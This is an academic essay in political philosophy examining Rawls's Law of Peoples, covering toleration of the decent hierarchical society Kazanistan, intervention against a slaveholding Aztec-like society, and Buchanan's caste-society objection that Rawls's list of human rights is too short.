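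The middle rows matter more for the list itself. In the master's thesis *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, Shang (2021) points out that the case for respecting decent peoples relies heavily on how they treat dissent, although the human rights Rawls recognizes do not include a right to express it. Shang imagines a government that censors the press, employs secret police and prosecutes a handful of critics on pretexts such as tax evasion. These measures frighten everyone else into silence without obviously violating the short list.

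The example is partly unfair to Rawls. A court that punishes critics for offenses it overlooks in loyal citizens does not treat similar cases similarly, so it violates formal equality. But a censorship statute that officials apply evenly violates none of the human rights Rawls lists on page 65. A government that enforced one would not be decent, because officials cannot answer objections that they prevent people from making. It would lose recognition as an equal but keep its immunity from sanctions and force. Shang sees no principled reason for this immunity and thinks other governments should at least condemn such a regime publicly.

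### Rawls's reasons for tolerating Kazanistan

Rawls's reasons for accepting a decent people run together in the text, but they are claims of different kinds, and an objection to one may leave the others untouched:

1. A society's failure to be liberal does not by itself show that outsiders may penalize it (p. 60).
2. Denying a decent people respect causes resentment and requires strong reasons (pp. 61–62).
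3. Self-determination is a good for a people (pp. 61, 85).
4. A decent people is more likely to reform itself if liberal peoples respect it (pp. 61–62).

The claim about penalties is that "not liberal" doesn't imply "properly subject to sanctions" without another premise. This shifts the burden of argument without showing that sanctions would be wrong. David Reidy, whom Shang quotes, gives an example that makes the missing premise hard to accept. If only societies with a modest set of liberal and democratic rights had a claim against interference, then England and the United States at the end of the nineteenth century would have had no right against foreign coercion meant to secure the vote for women. But the example is better suited to ruling out coercion than to supporting recognition, because one can think that other governments should have left both countries alone without thinking that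 either deserved the standing of a fully acceptable member.

Resentment alone is too broad a reason for toleration, since people who live under an outlaw government may also resent foreign sanctions. Rawls also needs to show that a decent people's resentment is legitimate. He argues that it is legitimate because such a people protects human rights, gives its members a substantial political role and answers dissent, so liberal peoples cannot offer the usual justifications for disrespect (p. 61). Much of the argument therefore depends on the quality of Kazanistan's institutions. If its consultation were a sham, its people would still resent disrespect, but their resentment would count for less.

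Self-determination is a reason to leave Kazanistan alone even if it never becomes liberal, and it is probably the most durable of the four reasons. But it is stronger for some members than for others. A Muslim who can aspire to govern has more say in the country's future than a Christian whose group the rulers consult before they decide.

Rawls hedges his prediction about reform. He contrasts respect with contempt and coercion but does not compare it with rewards. In *International Toleration*, a cosmopolitan reply to Rawls, Tan (2005) cites the European Union as an example of encouragement without force, since it makes membership conditional on liberal democratic reforms. The example does not refute Rawls, because countries that apply to join may already want to change, but it does show that a government can choose something between coercion and unconditional respect.

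Rawls concludes that mutual respect among peoples, with the reforms it may encourage, overrides the lack of liberal justice in decent societies (p. 62). Readers who give more weight to the excluded non-Muslims can accept all four claims and still reject this conclusion.

### Criticism, loans and subsidies

Toleration leaves citizens free to criticize Kazanistan and to raise money for its reformers. Rawls says liberal peoples have a right to raise critical objections (p. 84), so perhaps their governments may do so too, though he does not discuss official criticism separately. But he thinks an organization such as the United Nations, in its ideal form, should not offer its members incentives to become more liberal, because this would lead to serious conflict among them. A decent people may itself request a loan for liberal reforms from a body like the International Monetary Fund, which should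 treat the request like any other (pp. 84–85). He adds that the actual Fund often attaches conditions that seem to require more liberal institutions (p. 85, n. 30).

Rawls objects to subsidies from a liberal government because the government's duty to assist burdened peoples is more important and its policy should not "take on the appearance of being coercive" (p. 85). This seems to be the weakest part of his position. A prosperous Kazanistan could decline the money, and a large private foundation might put more pressure on it than a small government grant. Rawls's best defense is probably that officially paying a people to change its constitution implies a low opinion of that constitution, which is hard to reconcile with recognizing the people as an equal. Even Jenkins, who accepts most of Rawls's argument, is concerned that Rawls groups every kind of pressure together and rules it all out.

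Tan thinks that private citizens' freedom to criticize is irrelevant, because toleration is a principle for institutions and the dispute is about which institutions the world should have. On this cosmopolitan view, liberal governments should withhold recognition from decent peoples and encourage them to change through negotiation, trade incentives, educational exchange and, in suitable conditions, trade penalties. Military force would still have to meet the usual tests of a just war, such as last resort and proportionality, and here Tan expects little practical difference from Rawls. The disagreement over Kazanistan is about its standing and about pressure short of war, since nobody in this debate proposes to invade it.

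Tan goes too far, however, in claiming that Rawls leaves no moral basis for criticizing decent peoples. Rawls says that a decent hierarchical society does not treat its own members reasonably or justly as free and equal citizens (p. 83).

### The analogy with toleration at home

Rawls presents toleration of decent peoples as an extension of the toleration liberals already practice at home (p. 59). A liberal society respects its citizens' religious and moral doctrines if citizens pursue them in ways compatible with a reasonable political conception of justice. Similarly, he argues, a liberal people should accept a nonliberal society if its institutions meet certain conditions and it honors a just Law of Peoples.

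Tan replies that liberals tolerate illiberal doctrines at home only within a liberal constitution. A church may reserve its priesthood for men, but it may not take over the state and reserve the judiciary for its own members. Kazanistan's established religion has done something very close to that. Domestic toleration covers nonliberal views about religion and philosophy, and Tan sees no justification for Rawls's extension of it to nonliberal ways of exercising political power.

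Rawls's comparison of peoples with churches and universities addresses a different complaint, that treating peoples as equals is inconsistent when they do not treat their own members as equals. Universities, like the Catholic and Congregational churches, differ in how hierarchical they are. Some choose their presidents through a kind of consultation hierarchy, and others hold elections in which even undergraduates vote, sometimes with extra votes for members of higher status. Despite these differences, the universities can still be treated as equals for certain purposes (pp. 69–70).

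The comparison rebuts the charge of inconsistency but not Tan's objection, because the examples share the feature Tan points to. An undergraduate who has no say in choosing a university's president is still a citizen who can vote and can sue the university in an independent court, whereas a non-Muslim in Kazanistan has no constitution beyond Kazanistan's own to rely on.

Maffettone's *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* defends Rawls on other points but leaves this one to Thomas Porter's 2012 article, which Maffettone considers a strong answer. According to Maffettone, Porter argues that the same principle of justification underlies domestic and international toleration. Liberals owe a justification to nonliberal parties who are willing to comply, for the right reasons, with a liberal conception of justice. That conception governs the constitution at home and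 is the Law of Peoples abroad. Kazanistan would then resemble a traditional church that sincerely accepts the constitution, not one that has taken control of the state.

This repairs the analogy if liberals owe a justification to peoples rather than to persons. But Maffettone traces the principle to respect for persons, and Kazanistan's non-Muslims are persons too. Rawls can answer that their own government, not liberal foreign policy, excludes them from office. Still, liberal peoples give that government some of its standing when they recognize it, and the analogy does not explain why the non-Muslims should accept this. Tan's objection therefore holds in part, because domestic toleration cannot justify tolerating Kazanistan without Rawls's other reasons.

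Tan also turns the charge of begging the question back on Rawls. He argues that a theory of justice should determine the limits of toleration, so one cannot reject a longer list of rights on the ground that it would be intolerant of decent peoples. Charles Beitz, whom Tan cites, likewise suspects that Rawls assumes such peoples should be tolerated when he ought to test that assumption. For Tan, the only way to answer the charge is to find a reason for the short list that does not come from a prior wish to accommodate nonliberal societies.

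Liberal peoples would have some reason to prefer a short list of human rights even without the example of Kazanistan. They already protect basic liberties at home, but Maffettone worries that a longer list could take away their democratic control over how those liberties are interpreted. He imagines a liberal people under recurrent terrorist attack that decides to restrict speech indirectly supporting the terrorists. In his view, its own citizens should settle whether the restriction is justified, not the Society of Peoples.

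The reply refutes the claim that Rawls could have reached the short list only by accommodating decent peoples, but it does not show that the list is the right length. An international principle could require freedom of speech in general terms and leave hard cases to each country, which would reduce self-determination only modestly. Maffettone claims only that there is a trade-off which critics have to acknowledge. Tan would in any case let representatives of individuals choose the principles, and self-determination might then matter less.

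### Whether a decent people must oppress its dissenters

Another objection uses Rawls's earlier work against him. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he holds that free institutions lead people to adopt many religions and philosophies, and that a society could remain united around one of these doctrines only by using state power oppressively. As Maffettone reconstructs their argument, Neufeld (2005), in *Civic respect, political liberalism, and non-liberal societies*, and Simon Caney apply this to decent peoples. Kazanistan contains several religions and permits dissent, but its idea of the common good rests on one religion. By Rawls's reasoning, it should therefore need oppression to hold together, yet he describes its members as supporting it freely.

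Maffettone answers that every state curtails differences among its members to some degree, and that this counts as oppression only by some standard of how a state should use its power. In *Political Liberalism* the standard is the set of basic liberties in a democratic constitution. Applying that standard to Kazanistan assumes that every society should be liberal, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

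Maffettone also disputes the premise about diversity. He expects deep and lasting disagreement when a constitution protects free expression and inquiry. Under decent institutions, people might divide less sharply over religion and morality, so the state would need less force to maintain a common outlook. He does not deny that some disagreement would remain, or suggest that officials could simply suppress it.

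The point about benchmarks is sound, but it needs a limit, because if each society could set its own standard, no government would ever count as oppressive. Rawls avoids this result because the short list and the duty to answer dissent apply to every decent people, whatever its traditions. By that standard, a government can close the judiciary to non-Muslims without oppressing them, but not jail them for worship. Neufeld and Caney have therefore not shown that the idea of a decent people contradicts Rawls's earlier work.

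The reply about diversity is less convincing. Kazanistan's minorities arrived through conquest and immigration, so their beliefs do not depend on liberal freedoms, and there is no reason to expect those beliefs to fade without them. Rawls expects the minorities to be less attached to some of the country's priorities than Muslims are, though he conjectures that they will still regard these priorities as significant (p. 77). Moreover, Tan suspects that a hierarchical society in which nobody objects may be a tyranny that has stifled opposition through religious or political indoctrination. The objection therefore remains as a doubt about whether such a people could exist for long, which concerns real governments rather than the consistency of Rawls's theory.

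### People who reject the common good idea itself

A devout woman who thinks Kazanistan's marriage law rests on a misreading of Islam can take her complaint to the assemblies and expect an answer. A woman who wants a secular constitution cannot expect one, because the duty to reply covers only dissent that accepts the basic framework. The short list protects her freedom to hold that view but does not clearly protect her freedom to campaign for it. Tan finds this paradoxical, since the hierarchy that limits her protest is the thing she is protesting against. Jenkins acknowledges that the woman's only option is to emigrate.

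Much therefore depends on the right to emigrate, and Tan gives two reasons to doubt that it is enough. Leaving a country usually means leaving one's family, language and culture, a much greater sacrifice than leaving a church. Rawls himself calls emigration a grave step in *Political Liberalism*. The emigrant also needs somewhere to go, and Rawls allows peoples at least a qualified right to limit immigration. Refugee law would not help her, because the 1951 convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and a people that persecuted her would not be decent.

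Rawls considers the objection that a right to emigrate is pointless without a right to be admitted somewhere. He replies that the rights to marry and to make promises also depend on a second person (p. 74, n. 15). But assisted emigration is partly meant to compensate for unequal treatment, and nobody offers the right to marry for that purpose. A right offered as compensation must be one that people can use. Kazanistan can pay for a dissenter's ticket but cannot make another country admit her. If liberal peoples recognize Kazanistan as an equal partly because its dissenters may leave, they have a strong reason to admit those dissenters, but Rawls does not ask them to.

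## A slaveholding society resembling the Aztecs: what happens below the limit

Kazanistan's dissenters may have nowhere to emigrate to, but they are safe at home. In a footnote on intervention, Rawls describes a society where many people lack even that safety (pp. 93–94, n. 6). It is a developed society resembling the Aztecs that does no harm to any law-abiding people, but it holds its own lower class as slaves and keeps the younger ones available for human sacrifice in its temples. Rawls asks whether outsiders may ever interfere with such a state simply because it violates human rights, when it is no danger to them and may be quite weak.

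The example is useful mainly for showing what Rawls thinks liberal and decent peoples may do to a society that falls below his limit. It does little to test how long the list of rights should be, because slavery violates the right to liberty and human sacrifice violates the right to life, and critics who want a longer list would keep both rights.

### From persuasion to force

Rawls first sets aside societies that have no contact with liberal or decent ones, because outsiders cannot influence them. He still holds that human rights apply to these societies, as to every other, whether or not anyone there supports those rights (pp. 80–81). The Aztec-like society is more developed and wants trade or other cooperation, so other peoples could try to influence it by withholding these.

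Rawls begins by looking for a "tactful approach." He says the society must come to realize that it cannot take part in a system of social cooperation without honoring human rights, and that such a system would benefit it. This argument may not persuade the society's rulers, who may benefit from slave labor even if the society as a whole does not. Rawls also argues that a slave system cannot belong to an international system of cooperation because slavery is not cooperation at home. But a slaveholding state can keep its treaties and pay its debts, and Rawls stresses the difference between how peoples treat one another and how they treat their own members (p. 83). His argument works better as a warning that other peoples will refuse to cooperate.

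In the main text, Rawls explains how well-ordered peoples might back up this warning (p. 93). They should establish a common forum, either within the United Nations or through separate alliances, where they can agree on a policy and publicly expose the cruel institutions of oppressive regimes. Rawls thinks even outlaw regimes care somewhat about such criticism, especially when they cannot easily dismiss its basis as merely Western, but he doubts that it will be effective alone. Well-ordered peoples may also need to deny the regime economic and other assistance, or refuse to admit it as a member in good standing to mutually beneficial arrangements. In the footnote, he adds that if the offenses are "egregious" and the society does not respond to sanctions, forceful intervention would be acceptable and even called for.

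Rawls treats the choice among these measures largely as a matter of political judgment about their likely consequences (p. 93). In a slave society the consequences are hard to predict, because an embargo may hurt the slaves before it hurts their owners. The temple killings may also continue while other governments wait to see whether sanctions work. Rawls does not say how long they should wait or whether they may ever skip a step.

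Rawls also doesn't say who may authorize force. Terry Nardin notes in *The Moral Basis of Humanitarian Intervention* that the United Nations Charter, taken literally, forbids armed intervention even to protect human rights, although an older tradition accepted reasons for war besides self-defense. Rawls is closer to that tradition here, but his text is not entirely consistent. On page 94 he writes that well-ordered peoples wage war only against states whose expansionist aims threaten them, which would rule out war against the Aztec-like society. On page 79, however, he allows war both in self-defense and, in grave cases, to protect human rights. The principle on page 94 probably covers only defensive wars, the main subject of that part of the book.

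If an intervention led to war, Rawls's rules for conducting war would presumably still apply. Well-ordered peoples must respect the human rights of enemy soldiers and civilians, partly to teach them by example what those rights are (p. 96). After the war, the defeated society is to have an autonomous, well-ordered regime (p. 98). The intervening peoples could therefore free the slaves but not annex the country. Rawls also holds that leaders, not ordinary civilians, are responsible for an outlaw state's war (p. 95). This is less convincing for slavery, since many ordinary people may take part in it as owners, traders and overseers.

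### Why a harmless state counts as an outlaw

In the main text, Rawls defines outlaw states as regimes that think they have sufficient reason to go to war if it might advance their interests (p. 90). The Aztec-like society does not fit this definition. It counts as an outlaw only under the footnote on peaceful violators of human rights, where Rawls adds that they may be subject to "some kind of intervention in severe cases" (p. 90, n. 1).

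The footnote also specifies that these states do not suffer from unfavorable conditions, which distinguishes them from burdened societies. If people's right to subsistence goes unfulfilled because their country lacks the resources and institutions to feed them, well-ordered peoples have a duty to help. If the government could feed them but chooses not to, it is an outlaw and should face sanctions.

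One of Rawls's reasons for refusing to tolerate outlaw states does not apply to peaceful ones. He calls outlaw states "aggressive and dangerous" and says that all peoples are safer if such states change or others force them to change (p. 81). Even if regimes that rule by terror at home usually become dangerous abroad, Rawls's example stipulates that the society is harmless. In a footnote, he acknowledges that the question of interfering with weak and peaceful violators must be faced at some point (p. 81, n. 26).

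Rawls's other reason comes from his account of sovereignty, which gives no government a right to do as it likes with its own population. He writes that refusing to tolerate outlaw states is "a consequence of liberalism and decency" (p. 81). On this view, intervention does not deprive the slaveholding rulers of anything they were entitled to. *Principles for The Law of Peoples* (2007) makes a similar point by ranking Rawls's principles in strict order of priority, so that the duty not to intervene in a society applies only once that society honors human rights.

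Rawls says that a slave society lacks a *decent* system of law, because its economy depends on commands that masters impose by force (p. 65). This holds even if the rulers govern through statutes and courts. He does not want to argue that the American South before the Civil War had no system of law (p. 66, n. 5).

This explains why the rulers have no valid complaint against intervention, but not why anyone should intervene. If the society threatens nobody abroad, the obvious reason to intervene is the wrong it does to the slaves. In this case, Rawls's theory of relations among peoples relies entirely on the claims of individuals. A liberal cosmopolitan will agree that the slaves' claims can justify intervention, and ask why other individual claims, such as a claim to political equality, should have no effect on how outsiders treat the government of the people who hold them.

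### Immunity from force and equal standing

Unlike the Aztec-like society, a benevolent absolutism may defend itself (p. 92), but it is not a full member of the Society of Peoples. Rawls therefore uses a lower threshold for immunity from sanctions and force, and a higher one for equal standing. The table shows how both apply to four societies.

| Society | Peaceful abroad | Honors human rights | Gives members a real political role | Immune from sanctions and force | Equal standing |
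|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanistan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benevolent absolutism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Aztec-like society | Yes | No | Not for the slaves | No | No |
| Expansionist state that honors human rights at home | No | Yes | Possibly | No | No |

Losing immunity does not make a society a legitimate target for every invader. A neighbor that attacked the Aztec-like society for its gold would still be fighting an unjust war. Rawls doesn't say whether the society could rightly resist, since the right of self-defense he states on page 92 covers only societies that honor human rights. Presumably it could, because the slaves would gain nothing from a change of masters.

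The lower threshold is less clear than the table suggests, because Rawls says on page 63 that benevolent absolutisms honor "most" human rights. If he means most of the rights on his own list, such a society violates at least one of them and does not meet the condition that rules out intervention (p. 80). It would then be hard to distinguish from a mild outlaw state. He may instead have meant a longer list, such as the Universal Declaration, which includes a right to take part in government that a benevolent absolutism denies. Either way, this type of society has a secure right to defend itself only if the wording on pages 4 and 92 takes precedence over that on page 63.

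It is also unclear what a benevolent absolutism loses by lacking equal standing. Rawls proposes a common forum that would form a policy toward all regimes that are not well-ordered, and its long-run aim is for every society to become a full member (p. 93). Benevolent absolutisms are among these regimes, but if they are immune from economic and diplomatic sanctions, other peoples can do little more than criticize them and exclude them from the associations that well-ordered peoples form. Excluding a country from a trade agreement may hurt it as much as a mild economic sanction would. The practical difference between equal standing and mere immunity therefore depends on where one draws the line between refusing a benefit and imposing a penalty, and Rawls does not draw that line.

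### Whether the link with intervention makes the list too short

James Nickel, a philosopher of human rights, objects that Rawls confuses human rights with rules about coercive intervention. According to *Human Rights and Liberal Toleration* (2015), which defends Rawls, Nickel calls Rawls's account "ultraminimalist" and blames this partly on an excessive wish to accommodate illiberal governments.

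In *On the nature of human rights*, John Tasioulas (2011) develops the objection in more detail. He defends what he calls the orthodox view, that human rights are moral rights all people have simply because they are human. Tasioulas reads Rawls as starting from the rights of a liberal constitution and selecting those whose severe and widespread violation gives well-ordered societies a case for military intervention, though other considerations may outweigh it. Few rights meet this test, so Rawls's list is much shorter than those in the main human rights documents.

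Most work on human rights does not involve force. Tasioulas, drawing on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, points out that governments recognize rights in non-binding declarations, while private organizations monitor violations, publish their findings and try to turn public opinion against those responsible. In an example of Sen's, a quick, rude speaker snubs a slower one at a public meeting. The slower speaker may well have a right to better treatment, although a law punishing the snub would be a bad idea. If people can have rights that should not be written into law, they can certainly have rights that give foreigners no reason to invade.

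Joseph Raz, in *Human rights without foundations* (2010), also ties human rights to international action, but more loosely. As Tasioulas explains it, Raz's view is that a human right is one whose violation gives outsiders a reason for action, military or not, that the state's sovereignty would normally rule out. Tasioulas thinks this may still exclude too many rights. Few governments apart from China's regard public criticism by another state as an infringement of sovereignty, so rights whose violation only ever leads to criticism would not qualify.

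Raz also criticizes Rawls for conflating sovereignty with legitimate authority. A government can exceed its authority over its own people without giving other governments a reason to interfere, just as a private wrong does not always give strangers a reason to. Tasioulas concludes that one list of rights cannot determine both when a government is legitimate and when outsiders may intervene. Rawls can partly answer this with his two thresholds, because he does not treat human rights as a complete test of good government. But he makes every human right a condition of both immunity and equal standing, so the criticism applies to any right whose violation makes a regime unacceptable without justifying outside pressure.

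Charles Beitz goes further than Raz in *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009). Drawing on the history and practice of human rights since the Second World War, he describes them as matters of international concern and argues that a government's violation of them can justify responses "ranging from intervention to assistance." On this view, a government's failure to educate girls could be a human rights matter even if the only sensible response were to help build schools. In *Neo-Kantian Cosmopolitanism and International Law* (2019), Peter Sutch sees Beitz's book as part of a wider change among cosmopolitan critics of Rawls, who increasingly work with existing international law instead of arguing against the system of states from outside.

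Some critics would drop the connection to international action altogether. Jeremy Waldron, in *Human Rights: A Critique of the Raz/Rawls Approach*, argues that even the more cautious versions distract with side issues and neglect the continuity between human rights and rights at the national level. Tasioulas adds that anarchists and supporters of world government appeal to human rights when they argue against states, which would be odd if the idea of a human right referred to a system of states.

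These critics are right about human rights in general, but they make Rawls's position sound more military than it is. As Katzer points out, Rawls never says that every violation permits intervention. Rawls thinks support for human rights should be part of ordinary foreign policy (p. 65, n. 4), and the measures he describes on page 93 begin with public criticism. Tasioulas accepts Nickel's argument that Rawls treats purely verbal criticism as a diplomatic sanction. If so, honoring the short list would protect a government even from official rebuke. But Rawls expressly allows liberal peoples to raise critical objections (p. 84), which is strong evidence against this reading.

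Still, once Rawls allows responses of different severity, it is less clear why he needs a single short list of human rights. Liberal peoples could use a long list for criticism and aid, a shorter one for economic sanctions and a very short one for war.

Rawls's best reply is that the conditions that might trigger the use of force should be narrow. War kills people who had no part in the original wrong, and a government with other motives can use human rights as a pretext. Many supporters of a long list of rights could accept this reply. In *The Choices for the International Human Rights Movement* (Carnegie Council, 2001), a human rights activist argues that the movement should call for military intervention only when it is the last feasible way to stop genocide or comparable mass slaughter and is likely to do more good than harm.

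By that standard, slavery without mass killing would not justify an invasion. *Sovereignty and human rights*, a chapter on the ethics of war, sets a different threshold and includes mass enslavement among the crises that humanitarian interventions respond to. Rawls's example combines slavery with ritual killing, so it does not show whether he would consider slavery alone egregious enough.

The reply also supports a list even shorter than Rawls's, since hardly anyone would start a war to protect personal property or to make courts apply their rules consistently. Rawls avoids this consequence by reserving force for grave cases, but that weakens the argument for leaving other rights out. If the gravity of an offense decides whether force is permissible, liberal peoples could add elementary education to the list without permitting a war over schools. The risk of war thus justifies the short list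 less than it appears to. The risk of economic sanctions justifies it somewhat better, because governments impose sanctions more readily and they can seriously harm ordinary people.

This justification for a narrow list mostly disappears when the list is used for reporting or assistance instead of sanctions. A mistaken report about girls' schooling does far less damage than a mistaken embargo, and a government can reply to a report or decline an offer of teachers. A list for these milder purposes can therefore include education, free expression and equal treatment without the dangers that a longer list would create if it were used for sanctions. Self-determination might still be a reason to leave out some of these rights, but it is a weaker objection to a report than to a penalty.

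A longer list still needs a test for what belongs on it. James Griffin, writing in the same collection as Tasioulas, observes that groups are tempted to call whatever they care about most a human right, because a right lets them demand what they would otherwise have to ask for as a kindness. He would limit human rights to protections of autonomy and liberty, which he considers the core of human agency. Others would include basic needs or fairness. Any of these tests could keep trivial claims off a list used for criticism or aid, and none requires asking whether a violation would justify sanctions or force.

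## A society with a hereditary caste and excluded women: the objection that the list is too thin

Slavery and human sacrifice violate any list of human rights that Rawls's critics would propose. To show that Rawls's list misses less extreme wrongs, the philosopher Allen Buchanan imagines a society with a permanent, hereditary caste whose members live in poverty barely above subsistence (*Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*, 2004). Women have no opportunity for education, no part in politics, and may leave the home only under highly restrictive conditions. Cuffaro quotes the passage in *Which Rights are Basic Rights?* (2007) and defends Rawls against it.

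Buchanan claims that this society appears to violate nobody's human rights when judged by Rawls's list, which he calls "lean." His claim concerns only the list, and a society can honor the rights on the list without being decent.

### Which features violate the short list

The restriction on leaving home is the weakest part of Buchanan's example. Cuffaro points out that it conflicts with the freedom of movement in Article 13 of the Universal Declaration, which Rawls endorses (p. 80, n. 23). Rawls's list on page 65 doesn't include freedom of movement, but a right to liberty would be worth little to a woman who may not leave her house. Freedom of movement doesn't depend on equality, so reading it into the list is consistent with what Rawls says about unequal treatment. The same reasoning applies if husbands confine the women and the police do nothing, because Rawls expects a decent people's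 legal system to secure human rights for all its members (p. 65).

Women's exclusion from politics is a better example for Buchanan, since none of the rights Rawls lists on page 65 gives anyone a political role. Cuffaro suggests that Rawls might accept one part of Article 21, on equal access to public service. That seems unlikely, because Rawls calls Kazanistan decent even though it closes its highest offices to non-Muslims.

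Education is harder to judge. Cuffaro thinks that freedom of thought and conscience, in Article 18, presupposes a minimal freedom of education, though much less than the right in Article 26. This is plausible if the government forbids girls to learn to read, since it then controls what they can think about, but less so if it builds schools only for boys and leaves families free to teach their daughters at home. The women in Buchanan's example lack the opportunity for an education, which could result from either policy.

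Cuffaro's reply to the caste example concerns the caste's poverty. Subsistence, as Rawls uses the word, includes minimum economic security (p. 65, n. 1). Families who are one bad harvest away from hunger lack that security, so the caste may well fall below Rawls's minimum. But Buchanan could revise the example by raising their income a little. The caste's members would then have enough to live on but would still inherit a position they cannot leave, and Cuffaro's answer doesn't address that case. Freedom from forced occupation would help them if the law assigned them to particular work, but it wouldn't clearly help if the law only closed the better occupations to them. Formal equality permits caste rules as long as officials apply them evenly.

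Cuffaro also thinks Rawls would want to apply Article 2, which prohibits distinctions of sex, birth and social origin, to the articles Rawls endorses. This would rule out the caste and require an equal liberty of conscience, which Cuffaro acknowledges is missing from Rawls's list. He also replies that liberal democracies deny some of these rights to convicted criminals, but this is a poor comparison because prisoners lose rights for something they did, whereas the women and caste members in Buchanan's example never had them.

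Buchanan's example therefore needs revision. Suppose that women may go out and read whatever they can get hold of, but no school will admit them and no official will listen to them. The lowest caste has a small, secure income but no way to rise. This society arguably honors every right on Rawls's list (page 65).

### What the further conditions of decency add

The revised society is still not decent. Every member of a decent people belongs to a group that the rulers must consult (pp. 71–72, 77), and this society consults neither women nor, presumably, the caste. For women, Rawls also makes his suggestion about who should represent oppressed groups (p. 75) a requirement, so any body representing women's fundamental interests must include a majority of women (p. 110).

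Rawls would therefore refuse to recognize Buchanan's society as an equal. But this doesn't answer Buchanan, who is asking what counts as a violation of human rights. The answer has practical consequences in Rawls's theory, under which other peoples could criticize the revised society and exclude it from their associations, but could not impose sanctions on it for the sake of its women or lowest caste (p. 80).

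An embargo could easily hurt the lowest caste first, which might be a practical reason to accept this result. But Rawls holds that the society has a claim against sanctions even where they would work. It's hard to see how rulers who listen to neither women nor the lowest caste acquire such a claim. Self-determination cannot justify it, because more than half of the population has no say in the society's decisions.

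Consultation also protects people differently than a right does. If a body made up mostly of women advises the rulers to keep girls out of school, a mother who disagrees has already been consulted, and Rawls gives her only the chance to dissent again. A right to education would give her a claim that did not depend on what the other women wanted.

Buchanan's example can also be changed to satisfy the consultation requirement. The rulers now hear women and the caste through properly composed bodies and reply to every objection. They change nothing, because they sincerely believe that God assigned each caste and sex its place. A decent people's idea of justice has to take account of everyone's fundamental interests, but only as that society sees them (p. 67). These rulers think the caste's fundamental interest is to perform its duties. Rawls does write that liberal and decent societies must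 both guard against conventions that establish social ranks and require deference, since these can unjustly wound people's self-respect (p. 114). That would count heavily against a caste system. But he writes this while discussing inequality between rich and poor, and he never makes it a criterion of decency.

Whether the society passes seems to depend on the requirement that its officials' belief in the justice of the law be "not unreasonable." Buchanan complains that Rawls sets no minimum standard for acceptable reasons. He asks why anyone should respect as reasonable a defense of serious racial inequality that relies on sloppy reasoning and plainly false factual claims. The opening chapter of his collected essays, *Human Rights, Legitimacy, and the Use of Force*, is also about this complaint. Cuffaro replies that being reasonable, for Rawls, is about offering others fair terms and has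 little to do with the quality of one's evidence. He adds that no rational representative who didn't know people's race would agree to racial inequality.

That reply works for a liberal society, but Rawls says the original position is a liberal idea that doesn't apply to the domestic justice of a decent hierarchical people (p. 70), so it can't rule out a caste there. Rawls can partly answer Buchanan, because officials may not dismiss dissenters as incompetent (p. 72). A caste system defended by claiming that its lowest members are too stupid to govern themselves would therefore not count as decent, but one defended by a doctrine of divinely assigned duties might.

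### Human rights, liberal rights and the idea of cooperation

Freeman gives the most developed reason for keeping rights like the vote off the list. He argues that human rights and liberal rights both protect what Rawls calls the moral powers, the capacities for a sense of justice and for forming a view of what is good in life, but to different degrees. Human rights secure the minimum anyone needs to develop and use these powers at the basic level required to cooperate in any society. Liberal rights secure the full development of these powers in a democracy, and they depend on an ideal of citizens as free, reflective and self-governing.

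This distinction places political exclusion on the liberal side of the line, but the other features of Buchanan's society are harder to place. People in many societies have developed a sense of justice without going to school, so a lack of schooling need not prevent cooperation. But a woman confined to the home who meets almost nobody outside her family can hardly take part in the wider society's cooperation. The members of the caste can work, trade and keep their promises. They have no prospect of a better position, but Freeman's minimum doesn't seem to include one.

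Buchanan argues that cooperation is too weak an idea to support a satisfactory list. A society can be extremely unequal without relying mainly on force. His example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the rulers keep most people content in the stations they were bred for. A society may also give some weight to everyone's good while giving very little to that of some people. Cuffaro, drawing on an earlier article by Freeman, replies that this misrepresents Rawls. Social cooperation in *Political Liberalism* has a moral component because it takes place among reasonable people on fair terms, and Buchanan's caste does not live on fair terms with anyone.

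This defense proves too much. In *Political Liberalism*, fair terms are those that free and equal citizens could accept. By that standard Kazanistan isn't a system of cooperation either, because non-Muslims there are not equal citizens. A caste society can qualify if cooperation means only that people follow shared rules without constant force, but every decent hierarchical people fails if it means living on fair terms in the liberal sense. Rawls needs a standard between these two and tries to describe it with the criteria of decency, but he cannot then derive those criteria from the idea of cooperation.

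Cuffaro's attempt to take the list itself from *Political Liberalism* has a similar problem. He quotes a passage that lists the basic liberties and says they all fall within Articles 3 to 18 of the Declaration. But the passage includes the political liberties and freedom of association, which the Declaration protects in Articles 20 and 21. It also describes the rights that liberal citizens have, and Rawls's human rights are only some of these (p. 81).

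### What Rawls says about women

Rawls says much more about women than page 65 suggests, though much of it concerns population. He lists the inequality and subjection of women among the causes of population pressure, and so of emigration (p. 9). When he discusses burdened societies in §15, he recommends "the elements of equal justice for women" as the simplest, most effective and most acceptable way to relieve that pressure (p. 110). His example is the Indian state of Kerala, which he says empowered women in the late 1970s to vote and take part in politics, to receive an education, and to own and manage property. Citing the economist Amartya Sen, he reports that Kerala's birth rate fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991 without coercion, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0 (p. 110, n. 38).

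This argument for women's rights is instrumental, so it would give a government with no population problem no reason to educate girls. But on the next page Rawls adds a principle that doesn't depend on birth rates. A religion cannot justify persecuting other religions or subjecting women by claiming that it needs to do so to survive. "Basic human rights are involved," he writes, and these belong to the institutions of all liberal and decent societies (p. 111). He also notes that many Muslim writers deny that Islam sanctions the inequality of women and attribute it to other historical causes (p. 110, n. 39).

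The most demanding passage is in an example about savings and population growth. Rawls describes two countries, each either liberal or decent, that both provide the elements of equal justice for women "as required by a well-ordered society" (p. 117). Decent peoples are well-ordered by definition, so they would have to meet this requirement. In a footnote, Rawls includes liberty of conscience and freedom of religion among these elements, and assumes that neither religion nor social position coerces the women into having children (p. 118, n. 52).

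Rawls can hardly mean that a decent people must give women the vote, as Kerala did, since a decent people might not give anyone an equal vote. He could mean that women must have whatever education, property and political role men have. If so, a society that educated only boys would not be decent, and the part of Buchanan's example that concerns women would no longer be an objection to the theory as a whole, though it would still be an objection to the list.

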